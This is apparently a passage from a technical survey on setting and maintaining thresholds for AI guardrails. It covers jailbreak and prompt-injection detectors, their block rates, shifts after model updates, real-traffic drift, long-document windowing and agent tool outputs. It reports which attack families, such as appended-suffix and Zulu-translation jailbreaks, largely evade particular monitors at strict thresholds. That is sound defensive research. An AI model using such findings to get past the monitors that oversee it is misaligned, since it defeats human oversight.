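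In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail that flags an AI agent's email reply if it overlaps heavily with the emails the agent retrieved. The test used 192 legitimate replies written by one language model, eight for each of 24 request templates. At the default threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail flagged 36.5% of them. Resampling whole templates gave a 95% interval of 21.9% to 51.6%. Treating the replies as independent would give about 30% to 43%, less than half as wide. The template-based interval is wider partly because Xiao's resampling also varied the mix of tasks, and DonkeyRail flagged most quotations but no ordinary acknowledgements.

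Calibration failures are also less surprising when replies share templates. Xiao set a second threshold on another 192 replies, using a rule that allowed at most three false alarms. The threshold produced no false alarms on those replies but 15 on the 192 replies from new templates. If all 384 replies were independent, the chance that the 15 highest scores would all come from the new templates would be below 1 in 40,000. But two templates are enough to produce 15 false alarms, and the two highest-scoring of the 48 templates would both be new ones about a quarter of the time. The two sets of replies also used source emails in different formats, so chance may not be the whole explanation.

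Near-duplicate attacks can make U just as uncertain. Tehabsim and colleagues tested 500 attacks that share one harmful request and differ mainly in the characters added at the end. One detector on Llama-2 caught 11.4% of them when it blocked 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it blocked 7.6%. The usual error bar for 500 independent attacks, about three percentage points either way, doesn't show that a slightly lower T would catch all of them.

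Removing repeated requests would not have solved this, because Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 attacks in the same way from 850 different requests. The detector caught only 11.2% of them, compared with 93.5% without the added strings. Attacks should therefore be grouped by how they were built, as well as by the request they contain. If this leaves few groups, the test set is effectively small, however many prompts it contains.

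### When a gap looks like a plateau

Both measured error rates are constant between two neighbouring scores. In the upper tail of the harmless scores, the gaps between scores can be wide by chance, and the measured benign block rate stays flat across them even though the true rate keeps falling as the threshold rises. With 1,000 harmless prompts in the running example, the highest score exceeds the second-highest by 0.29 on average, and by more than the true plateau's width of 0.39 in about a quarter of samples.

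A small test set can even show a plateau where none exists. Suppose the mean attack score is 3 instead of 4, so that no threshold meets both limits. With 50 harmless prompts and 50 attacks, the limits allow no false alarms and up to five missed attacks. The measured L is then just above the highest harmless score, and in 18% of samples it falls below the measured U. In those samples, an operator would see a range of thresholds that met both limits on the test set and could not tell from the plot that it arose by chance.

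Adding independent prompts is the natural way to test whether a gap between scores is due to chance, because new scores tend to fill a chance gap. Some gaps persist because the guardrail rarely gives intermediate scores. For example, the reasoning guardrail in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* gives only about two inputs in a thousand a score strictly between 0 and 1.

### More data doesn't cure a shift

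The Beta distribution, the umbrella algorithm and the bootstrap all depend on future inputs coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and *ShiftGuard* states that its bounds don't cover arbitrary changes in the data. If real traffic differs from the calibration prompts, adding more of the same prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the difference.

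A larger sample can even remove some accidental protection against a shift in scores. Suppose harmless scores in the running example rise by 0.2 after calibration. With 1,000 prompts, the umbrella algorithm's median threshold of 2.60 would then block 0.8% of harmless inputs, still within the limit. With 5,000 prompts, its median threshold of 2.42 would block 1.3%. The larger sample removed most of the margin for sampling error, which would have covered the shift, and the operator hadn't added a separate margin for it.

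## Why does a small shift in scores change the benign block rate so much?

A block threshold sits where the number of harmless inputs falls quickly as the score rises. A modest upward shift in scores can therefore greatly increase the small number of harmless inputs above the threshold. In the running example, harmless scores centre on 0 and attack scores on 4. Raising the harmless scores by 0.27, a small fraction of that distance, doubles a benign block rate of 1%.

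### The density just below the threshold

Suppose every harmless score rises by a small amount δ while T stays where it is. The inputs that newly reach T are those that used to score between T − δ and T. If f is the density of harmless scores, their share of harmless traffic is about f(T)·δ, so the new block rate is roughly

B(T) + f(T)·δ = B(T) · (1 + δ · f(T)/B(T)).

The proportional increase is therefore δ times f(T)/B(T), the density at the threshold divided by the tail above it. Statisticians call this ratio the hazard rate.

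If harmless scores are normally distributed and the target block rate is 1%, T is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. The density there is 0.0267, so the ratio of density to block rate is 2.67. An upward shift of 0.1 standard deviations should then raise the block rate by about 27%. The exact increase is 30%, because the density is higher closer to the mean. With T at the harmless mean, the ratio is only 0.80, and the same shift would raise the block rate from 50% to 54%. This blocks many more additional inputs, but the proportional increase is only 8%.

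A wider spread of scores also pushes inputs over the threshold. As the spread grows, each score moves away from the mean in proportion to its distance from it. If the standard deviation grows by 10% and the mean stays the same, a score near T rises by about 0.21, which raises the block rate from 1% to about 1.7%.

| Target rate | T, in standard deviations | f(T)/B(T) | Shift that doubles the rate | Extra spread that doubles the rate | Rate after 10% more spread |
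|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 0.36 | 28% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.27 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 0.21 | 7% | 0.25% |

If benign scores are normally distributed, a given shift in scores changes the benign block rate by a larger percentage when the target rate is lower. This effect is stronger for changes in the spread of scores. The absolute change is smaller at lower target rates, since doubling a 0.1% rate blocks one more harmless request per thousand, compared with fifty more for doubling a 5% rate.

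### Heavier tails

Real scores often include more extreme values than normally distributed scores would. The next table compares the normal distribution, the logistic distribution and Student's t with five degrees of freedom, all with the same standard deviation. The logistic has a somewhat heavier tail than the normal, and Student's t has a much heavier one.

| Harmless scores | Doubling shift at 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% | 1% rate after 10% more spread |
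|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.7% |
| Logistic | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.5% |
| Student's t | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.4% |

A heavy tail falls slowly, so fewer inputs score just below the threshold T relative to the number already above it. The block rate therefore needs a larger shift to double. A stricter target is also no longer more fragile, because the shift needed to double the rate hardly changes with the target for a logistic distribution and grows as the target gets stricter for Student's t.

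A heavy-tailed guardrail's threshold has to start higher, so its smaller response to a shift doesn't make it safer. If the harmless scores in the running example followed the Student's t distribution in the table, L would be 2.61 instead of 2.33, and the plateau would shrink from 0.39 to 0.11, leaving far less room for a shift.

### Why AUROC doesn't register a common shift

Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change their order, so the ROC curve stays the same. But a frozen threshold then sits lower in both distributions, which moves the operating point along the curve. In the running example with T = 2.5, a rise of 0.3 in every score increases the benign block rate from 0.6% to 1.4% and reduces the attack success rate from 6.7% to 3.6%. A fall of 0.3 instead reduces the benign block rate to 0.3% and increases the attack success rate to 11.5%. Either shift breaks one of the two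 limits, although AUROC stays at 0.998.

Varshney (2026) demonstrates this on 1,200 constructed examples in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. A large common shift left the AUROC at 0.8037 but cut accuracy at the fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55%, not much better than guessing. Weakening the signal to 0.3 times its strength reduced accuracy to a similar 58%, but it also lowered the AUROC to 0.67. A steady AUROC therefore rules out a large loss of signal, but not a common shift.

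Even shifts that do affect AUROC change it little at first. In the running example, the gap between the two means must shrink from 4 to about 2.3 before AUROC falls by 0.05. If rising harmless scores caused all of that shrinkage, a threshold of 2.5 would then block 21% of harmless inputs.

### Sixteen model updates under a frozen threshold

A linear probe reads the activations of the model it protects, so its scores can change whenever that model changes. Guardrails that read text directly have a similar problem when their developers retrain them. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) notes that retraining tends to change a security detector's scores. The old raw threshold may then no longer give the same block rate.

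Shire and Kim, who also built PIDS-Bench, measured the effect of model updates on probes in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, using the older model's activations at the layer that gave the best AUROC.
2. They set T so that at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts scored at or above it.
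3. They replaced the older model with its successor and kept the probe, its input scaling and T unchanged.
4. They scored the same test prompts through both models and compared the error rates.

They did this with five probes per case and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into calibration and test parts. The 16 updates gave 18 cases because they tested two of them on two sets of prompts each.

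The first phase has nine cases. Six of its seven updates go from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to the instruct version that its developer trained to follow requests. The seventh goes from one base model to a newer one. In the tables, a block rate ratio of 2 means that the benign block rate doubled. The last column converts the change in block rate into the shift, in standard deviations, that would produce it if harmless scores were normally distributed and kept the same spread.

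| First-phase update | Prompts | Block rate ratio | Detection before and after | AUROC change | Equivalent shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | −0.006 | 1.29 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% → 89.4% | −0.004 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | +0.001 | 0.83 |
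| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.4 | 42.0% → 54.1% | +0.005 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 69.6% → 79.8% | +0.005 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.2 | 41.1% → 53.5% | +0.004 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | +0.004 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 3.1 | 38.0% → 57.0% | +0.004 | 0.47 |
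| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.000 | 0.48 |

The block rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases. In the first row, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% on average. (The ratio of 17.4 is higher than 15.12/1.01 because it averages the ratios from the individual divisions. The equivalent shift in that row uses the two average rates.)

Shire and Kim selected the nine updates in the second phase by a rule they fixed before computing any of that phase's evaluation scores. Four are new releases of instruct models. The other five are each one step in turning a base model into an instruct model: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, or a final stage. All nine use WildGuardMix.

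| Second-phase update | Block rate ratio | Detection before and after | AUROC change | Equivalent shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | −0.004 | −0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | −0.001 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | −0.004 | 0.01 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | −0.001 | 0.06 |
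| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | +0.003 | 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.000 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.000 | 0.02 |
| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | −0.001 | −0.09 |
| Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.000 | −0.04 |

Here the benign block rate at least doubled in two cases and at least halved in one, but no AUROC in either phase changed by more than 0.0058.

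Detection rose in all ten cases where the block rate doubled, as expected when scores rise together, so the increase isn't an improvement in the probe. On Aegis 2.0, the Mistral base-to-instruct update doubled detection, but if one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the share of blocked prompts that were harmful would fall from 3.8% to 0.5%. After the Mistral v0.1 to v0.2 update, the probe blocked far fewer prompts and missed most harmful ones. An operator who monitored only AUROC would have seen almost the same small dip in both updates.

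*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. By these criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 cases is stale. Ranking does sometimes fail. In Duan's own tests, 43% to 54% of probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC after fine-tuning, but only about 2% did after quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. Duan doesn't report block rates at a frozen threshold, so we can't tell from those tests how many of the probes that kept their ranking had a displaced operating point. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports another case in which ranking survives.

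This 2026 paper found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 30° to 35° in models trained to imitate a stronger model, but the AUROC of the old probes changed by at most 0.011.

### How far the two phases can be compared

The second phase looks much milder, but the two phases differ in more than their updates. In the first phase, Shire and Kim gave every model the bare prompt and averaged the activations over all its tokens. In the second, they wrapped the prompt in each instruct model's usual chat format and averaged over the user's message alone. The prompts also differ, and the first phase's list of updates wasn't chosen by a written rule. Shire and Kim therefore don't attribute the milder results to the kind of update.

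The input format may matter a great deal. Both second-phase updates that doubled the block rate also changed the text the model received. OLMo-2's base model received bare prompts and its successor received chat-formatted ones, while Llama-3.1 added a default system message. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that used only the last token of the formatted prompt, no block rate doubled and three at least halved. The block-rate ratio for the Llama update fell from 2.3 to 0.50. They also reselected the layers, so the token position may not explain the whole reversal. Still, an operator can't infer even the direction of the change from the name of the update.

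Some of the counts are also borderline, since the range across the random divisions includes ratios below 2 in four of the ten cases where the rate doubled. At a 5% target, the rate doubled in only five of the 18 cases. The sensitivity calculation predicts part of this drop, since a shift of 0.30 multiplies a 1% rate by 2.1 and a 5% rate by 1.8. The measured ratios for the Llama-3.1 base-to-instruct update, 2.2 and 1.8, are close to those predictions. For the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, the ratios of 3.2 and 1.8 are too far apart for a shift alone to explain.

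The type of processor and the use of a linear probe both seem unlikely to explain the increase. Running the same Mistral model on a different type of processor changed the block rate by less than 0.3%. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, the rate still at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cases.

The averages can hide larger changes for hard-benign prompts. Phi-3.5-mini raised the block rate on ordinary harmless prompts by 17%, but it more than doubled the rate on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound unsafe. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, a probe at a middle layer blocked 48% of XSTest prompts, up from 5%.

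### Why activations can look similar while scores move

A linear probe's score, before σ is applied, is w·ψ + b. If an update moves the average activation by d, the average score moves by w·d, so only the component of d along w changes the average score.

Shire and Kim tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B v0.1 themselves, using either Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, or PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that trains safe behaviour. After 25 training steps, the harmless prompts' activations had moved 29 standard deviations with Alpaca and 51 with PKU-SafeRLHF. Both movements were nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, with cosines of −0.001 for Alpaca and 0.041 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Multiplying length by cosine gives almost no movement along the probe's direction for Alpaca and about 2.1 standard deviations for PKU-SafeRLHF.

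The block rates followed the same pattern. At the worst layer, the rate was 1.6 times its target after Alpaca training and 21 times after PKU-SafeRLHF. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. This is plausible, but each dataset had only one training run on one model. The errors were largest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400.

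The geometry also explains why a general measure of similarity is a poor predictor of changes in the block rate. One such measure equals 1 when two sets of activations match up to rotation and scale. Between the Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 base models, it was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the block rate tripled.

### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim asked how much of the change in block rate comes from the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be these two numbers before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same numbers after it. Their two-moment model converts each old score x into

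x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀.

It then counts the share of converted scores at or above T. The conversion shifts and stretches the old distribution but keeps its shape, so the method doesn't assume normal scores. The result is the same as leaving the old scores alone and moving the threshold to

T* = μ₀ + (T − μ₁) · σ₀/σ₁.

For example, suppose scores are normally distributed with a 1% block rate, and the mean rises by 0.2 standard deviations and the spread by 10%. T* is then (2.33 − 0.2)/1.1 = 1.93, and the block rate is 2.7%. Either change alone would give about 1.7%. A 9% narrower spread would instead offset the same rise in the mean.

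Shire and Kim recorded their success criteria, then applied the model to the nine second-phase updates at seven layers each. The modelled change in block rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 57 of the 63 combinations (90.5%). A simpler version that ignored the change in spread was that close in 73% of them.

Many of these combinations were easy to match because the rate hardly moved. Among the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model matched 17 (77%) and the shift-only version matched 9 (41%). The gap was wider in the first phase, where 120 combinations changed that much and the two models matched 103 (86%) and 32 (27%) respectively. Changes in the spread of scores therefore account for much of the change in the block rate, and the equivalent shifts in the tables shouldn't be read as measured movements of the mean.

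The model explains the change only after the fact, because its inputs μ₁ and σ₁ come from running the test prompts through the updated classifier. Anyone who has those scores can count directly how many reach T. The model's success shows that moving and stretching the old distribution usually gives a close enough match to the new one near the threshold. Shire and Kim propose a check for operators that uses the same idea to estimate the new block rate from stored harmless prompts.

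The model's predictions were less accurate when Shire and Kim shifted every post-update score by a large constant. Only 66% were within a factor of 1.5, and all the misses came from downward shifts. Few harmless prompts remain above T after a downward shift, so both the prediction and the measurement depend on a handful of scores.

### Measured shifts against a plateau of 0.39

A threshold of about 2.52, in the middle of the running example's plateau, stays on the plateau if all scores move up or down together by as much as 0.196. The equivalent shift is smaller than 0.196 in only seven of the 18 cases, and these are the same seven in which the block rate neither doubled nor halved.

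Moving T to the upper edge would allow harmless scores to rise by the full 0.39, but six cases exceed that. It would also leave no room for attack scores to fall, as they did in the Mistral v0.1 to v0.2 update. Detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5% in that update, which corresponds to a fall of about 0.98 standard deviations if attack scores are normally distributed. With T at 2.52, a fall that large would raise the running example's attack success rate from 7% to about 31%.

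A frozen threshold would need a plateau about 2.3 wide to withstand both the largest rise in harmless scores (1.29) and this fall in attack scores. In the running example, the two means would have to be 5.9 standard deviations apart instead of 4. These figures assume that scores are normally distributed, but most of the first-phase cases had heavier upper tails than a normal distribution, so the shifts behind the measured block rates may well have been larger.

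The probes in the study had less room for scores to shift than the running example. At a 1% benign block rate, the best probe detected 83.1% of harmful prompts before its update, so its attack success rate was about 17%. With limits of 1% on the benign block rate and 10% on the attack success rate, none of the 18 cases had a plateau even before the update.

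## What happens when real traffic differs from the prompts used to set the threshold?

A threshold can fail even when the guardrail and the model behind it stay the same. If developers set T on a curated dataset and real users' harmless requests score higher than the harmless prompts in that dataset, the guardrail blocks more of those requests than intended.

### From curated instructions to real conversations

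Tehabsim and colleagues measured this effect on four detectors that read a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious.
- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces (the directions in which training on it would change the model's weights) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
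- HiddenDetect looks for refusal-related patterns in the activations.
- A linear probe learns from MTK's reference prompts.

A fifth detector uses perplexity and reads only the text. The tests paired all five detectors with four chat models, for 20 combinations, and covered twelve attack families.

For each combination, they set T to block 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same T to 500 prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real user messages to chatbots. MTK blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. The table shows all five detectors on Llama-2. The last two columns give the detection rate averaged over the twelve attack families, first with T set on Dolly and then with T reset to block 5% of ToxicChat prompts.

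| Detector | ToxicChat blocked, Dolly T | WildChat blocked, Dolly T | Attacks detected, Dolly T | Attacks detected, ToxicChat T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

The block rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations on each collection. The exception both times was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which blocked 2.6% of ToxicChat and 1.6% of WildChat.

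If harmless scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both datasets, MTK's block rates would correspond to upward shifts of 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations. The plateau in the running example is only 0.39 wide. With T at 2.52, near the middle of that plateau, these shifts would raise the benign block rate from 0.6% to between 1.9% and 6.9%.

Part of the explanation is that MTK's harmless reference prompts include 300 from Dolly, and the linear probe was trained on the same prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues removed these from the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts still resemble them and so score lower than real users' messages. This resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity detector has no reference prompts and still blocked 12.2% to 17.4% of ToxicChat.

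### Why sample size doesn't explain the gap

A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, so some of the excess could be due to chance. To check this, Tehabsim and colleagues compared the block rates with an upper bound of roughly 9% on what chance alone could plausibly produce. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 rates are above 9%, and most combinations still exceeded the bound after a correction for multiple comparisons.

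Second, they set MTK's threshold on random subsets of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set. These thresholds blocked fewer ToxicChat prompts than the Dolly threshold did. Since the samples were equally small, the difference must come from the kind of prompt. The Dolly threshold also worked as intended on Dolly itself, where MTK on Llama-2 blocked close to 5% of new prompts.

Attacks hidden among the supposedly harmless chats could also have raised the block rates. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak barely changed the rates, which rules out obvious attacks as the cause but not subtle ones.

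A badly matched benchmark can make a threshold useless. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector that scores how risk builds up over a conversation. With a threshold of 0.018, set on the CoSafe benchmark, the detector flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats. Two versions of a new benchmark gave thresholds of 0.994 and 0.643, and the detector flagged none of about 1,000 such conversations at either threshold. Resetting the threshold worked less well for a second detector, which still flagged 11.6% of harmless conversations with the first version and 20.0% with the second.

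### What recalibration costs

Resetting T on ToxicChat lowered MTK's benign block rate on new ToxicChat prompts to 3.2–5.4%. But average detection fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Only the threshold had changed, so the higher detection rates had depended on blocking far more than 5% of real users' prompts. HiddenDetect on Mistral was again the exception. Its Dolly threshold had been too high for ToxicChat, so resetting T raised detection, but only from 3.7% to 9.4%.

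Results differ widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. The table gives MTK's AUROC and detection rate for four of the twelve families, with T set on ToxicChat. SAA appends a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply, the Zulu attacks translate the request into Zulu, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates by trial and error.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
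|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |

On Llama-3, MTK caught one of 500 SAA attacks despite an AUROC of 0.918. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a classifier will catch most attacks when its threshold blocks few benign prompts. But if the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, MTK would have caught about 63% of the attacks at this AUROC, so the SAA scores must be concentrated below the threshold.

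The gaps also occur outside MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues examined 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model. In 11 of them, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%.

At a 1% benign limit, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, and MTK on Llama-2 caught 12.5%. The ranking of detectors for one attack family can also change completely. GradSafe caught 81.2% of SAA attacks on Llama-2 at the 5% limit and none at 1%. The perplexity detector caught all the SAA attacks at both limits, probably because the strings SAA adds look unlike ordinary text, but at 1% it caught an average of only 17.1% across the twelve families.

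### A threshold beside a sharp edge

MTK on Llama-2, the detector mentioned earlier, caught 11.4% of the SAA attacks when it blocked 5.4% of the harmless test prompts (27 of 500), and all of the attacks when it blocked 7.6% (38 of 500). The scores of 443 of the 500 attacks therefore lie in the same narrow range as the scores of just 11 harmless prompts.

With limits of 5% on benign blocking and 10% on attack success, this family has no plateau, because U is slightly below L. Raising the benign limit to 8% would create one. Reporting only the operating point at 5.4% would suggest that MTK can't detect SAA, while reporting only the point at 7.6% would suggest that it detects SAA perfectly. Both thresholds are next to the same edge, where a small change in T or in the attack scores could reverse the result.

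MTK's perfect detection of SAA on Mistral is similarly fragile. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the reference prompts, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. MTK's failure to detect SAA on Llama-3 was much more stable.

They also tried to repair the gap by replacing 200 of the malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones and resetting T each time. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. (These are averages over three sets of reference prompts, so the starting figure for Mistral differs from the 100% in the table.)

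### Real conversations also differ from one another

Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than those set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat also worked better on ToxicChat than those set on Dolly. But thresholds didn't transfer exactly between ToxicChat and WildChat in either direction.

An operator can't assume that a threshold set on public chat logs will give the same block rate on a particular product. People who agree to share conversations with a research chatbot may ask for different things than, for example, a bank's customers. Tehabsim and colleagues describe ToxicChat and WildChat as useful stand-ins for real traffic but say they don't represent every deployment.

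WildChat's harmless labels come from automatic classification, so some attacks may be wrongly labelled harmless. These would inflate the measured benign block rate and push a recalibrated T too high, especially at a 1% limit, where few prompts determine the threshold.

### Longer inputs have more chances to trigger a block

Harmless inputs can also score higher because they are longer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on long inputs was more than ten times as expensive, so the researchers used only shorter inputs to train the probes and choose the thresholds. One existing design, which takes a weighted average over the tokens, then raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

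Averaging can also hide an attack, since a short harmful passage barely changes the average score of a long document. Kramár and colleagues therefore developed a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, and it handled long inputs better than the earlier designs. Many text classifiers can read only a limited amount at once, so the system similarly splits a document into windows, scores each one and blocks the document if any window reaches T.

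The maximum protects a short attack from dilution, but it gives a long harmless document more chances to trigger a block. Suppose each harmless window reaches T with probability p, independently of the others. A document with N windows passes only if all of them score below T, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The benign block rate for documents is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each window independently has a p = 1% chance of being flagged, a document with N = 402 windows has a 98% chance of containing at least one flagged window. A window threshold that looks strict would therefore block nearly every document of that length.

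Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, give this formula and measure the effect on DeFuse, their detector for injections that wait for a trigger phrase. DeFuse scores windows of 15 words, each starting five words after the previous one. They cut 500 harmless documents of each length from a collection of emails and kept T at 0.5. The last column applies the formula with p = 2%, a value chosen here to fit their results.

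| Words | Windows | Harmless documents blocked | Formula with p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 8 | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

(The figure is 402 because a document with an injection has four more windows.) A single value of p nearly reproduces all seven rates, so length explains almost all of the increase. DeFuse's ranking barely worsened, and its AUROC was still 0.998 at 2,000 words.

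Neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words, so a phrase that triggers one will often trigger the next. The windows are therefore not independent, even though the formula fits well. When false alarms cluster like this, the classifier blocks fewer documents than the formula predicts from the true false-alarm rate per window, so the true rate for DeFuse is probably above the fitted 2%.

To limit the document rate to α, Szczepaniak and colleagues solve the formula for the window rate:

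α_window = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

For α = 1% and N = 402, the false-alarm rate per window must be 0.0025%, or one harmless window in 40,000. This calculation assumes that windows fire independently. Dividing α by N gives almost the same rate without that assumption, because the chance that at least one window fires can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. If false alarms cluster, both methods give a higher T than necessary.

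In the running example, a window rate of 0.0025% requires a threshold of about 4.06 instead of 2.33. An attack that fits in one window and has a mean score of 4 would then get past the guardrail about 52% of the time. A guardrail that has a plateau on short prompts can therefore have none on long documents, even though it scores each window the same way.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's tool outputs. In Liu's replay of AgentDojo, the average task had 3.5 outputs, and ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard each flagged about 30% of the harmless outputs. At that rate, the formula predicts that about 71% of tasks would stop. ProtectAI v2 stopped 69.1% of tasks, while PIGuard stopped 59.8% because its false alarms were concentrated in fewer tasks.

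### Agent tool outputs

Tool outputs differ from ordinary prompts in form as well as length. They often consist of records, lists and confirmation messages, in formats such as YAML or JSON. The table shows how six of Liu's detectors handled them. The first three percentage columns give the share of harmless inputs blocked at the default threshold, and the last three give the share of injections detected with T reset to block 1% of each benchmark's harmless inputs.

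| Detector | Ordinary text blocked | AgentDojo blocked | τ-bench blocked | AgentDojo detected | τ-bench detected | BIPIA detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
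| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |

Block rates can rise or fall when real traffic differs from the prompts used to set the threshold T. An operator who set T on ordinary text would get too many false alarms on tool outputs with ProtectAI v2. Qualifire Sentinel blocks far fewer tool outputs than ordinary text, so the operator would probably set T higher than tool outputs require.

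Formatting accounts for part of the change. Removing the YAML field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's benign block rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while detection stayed at about 74%. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text, and labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its benign block rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Such fixes take little work, but they didn't solve the problem at strict limits. With T reset to block 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections after the field names were removed.

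Liu attributes much of the variation in detection to the form of the training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, the benchmark on which it does best. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the others, so training on the wording gave it no advantage. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on injections placed in documents and tool responses.

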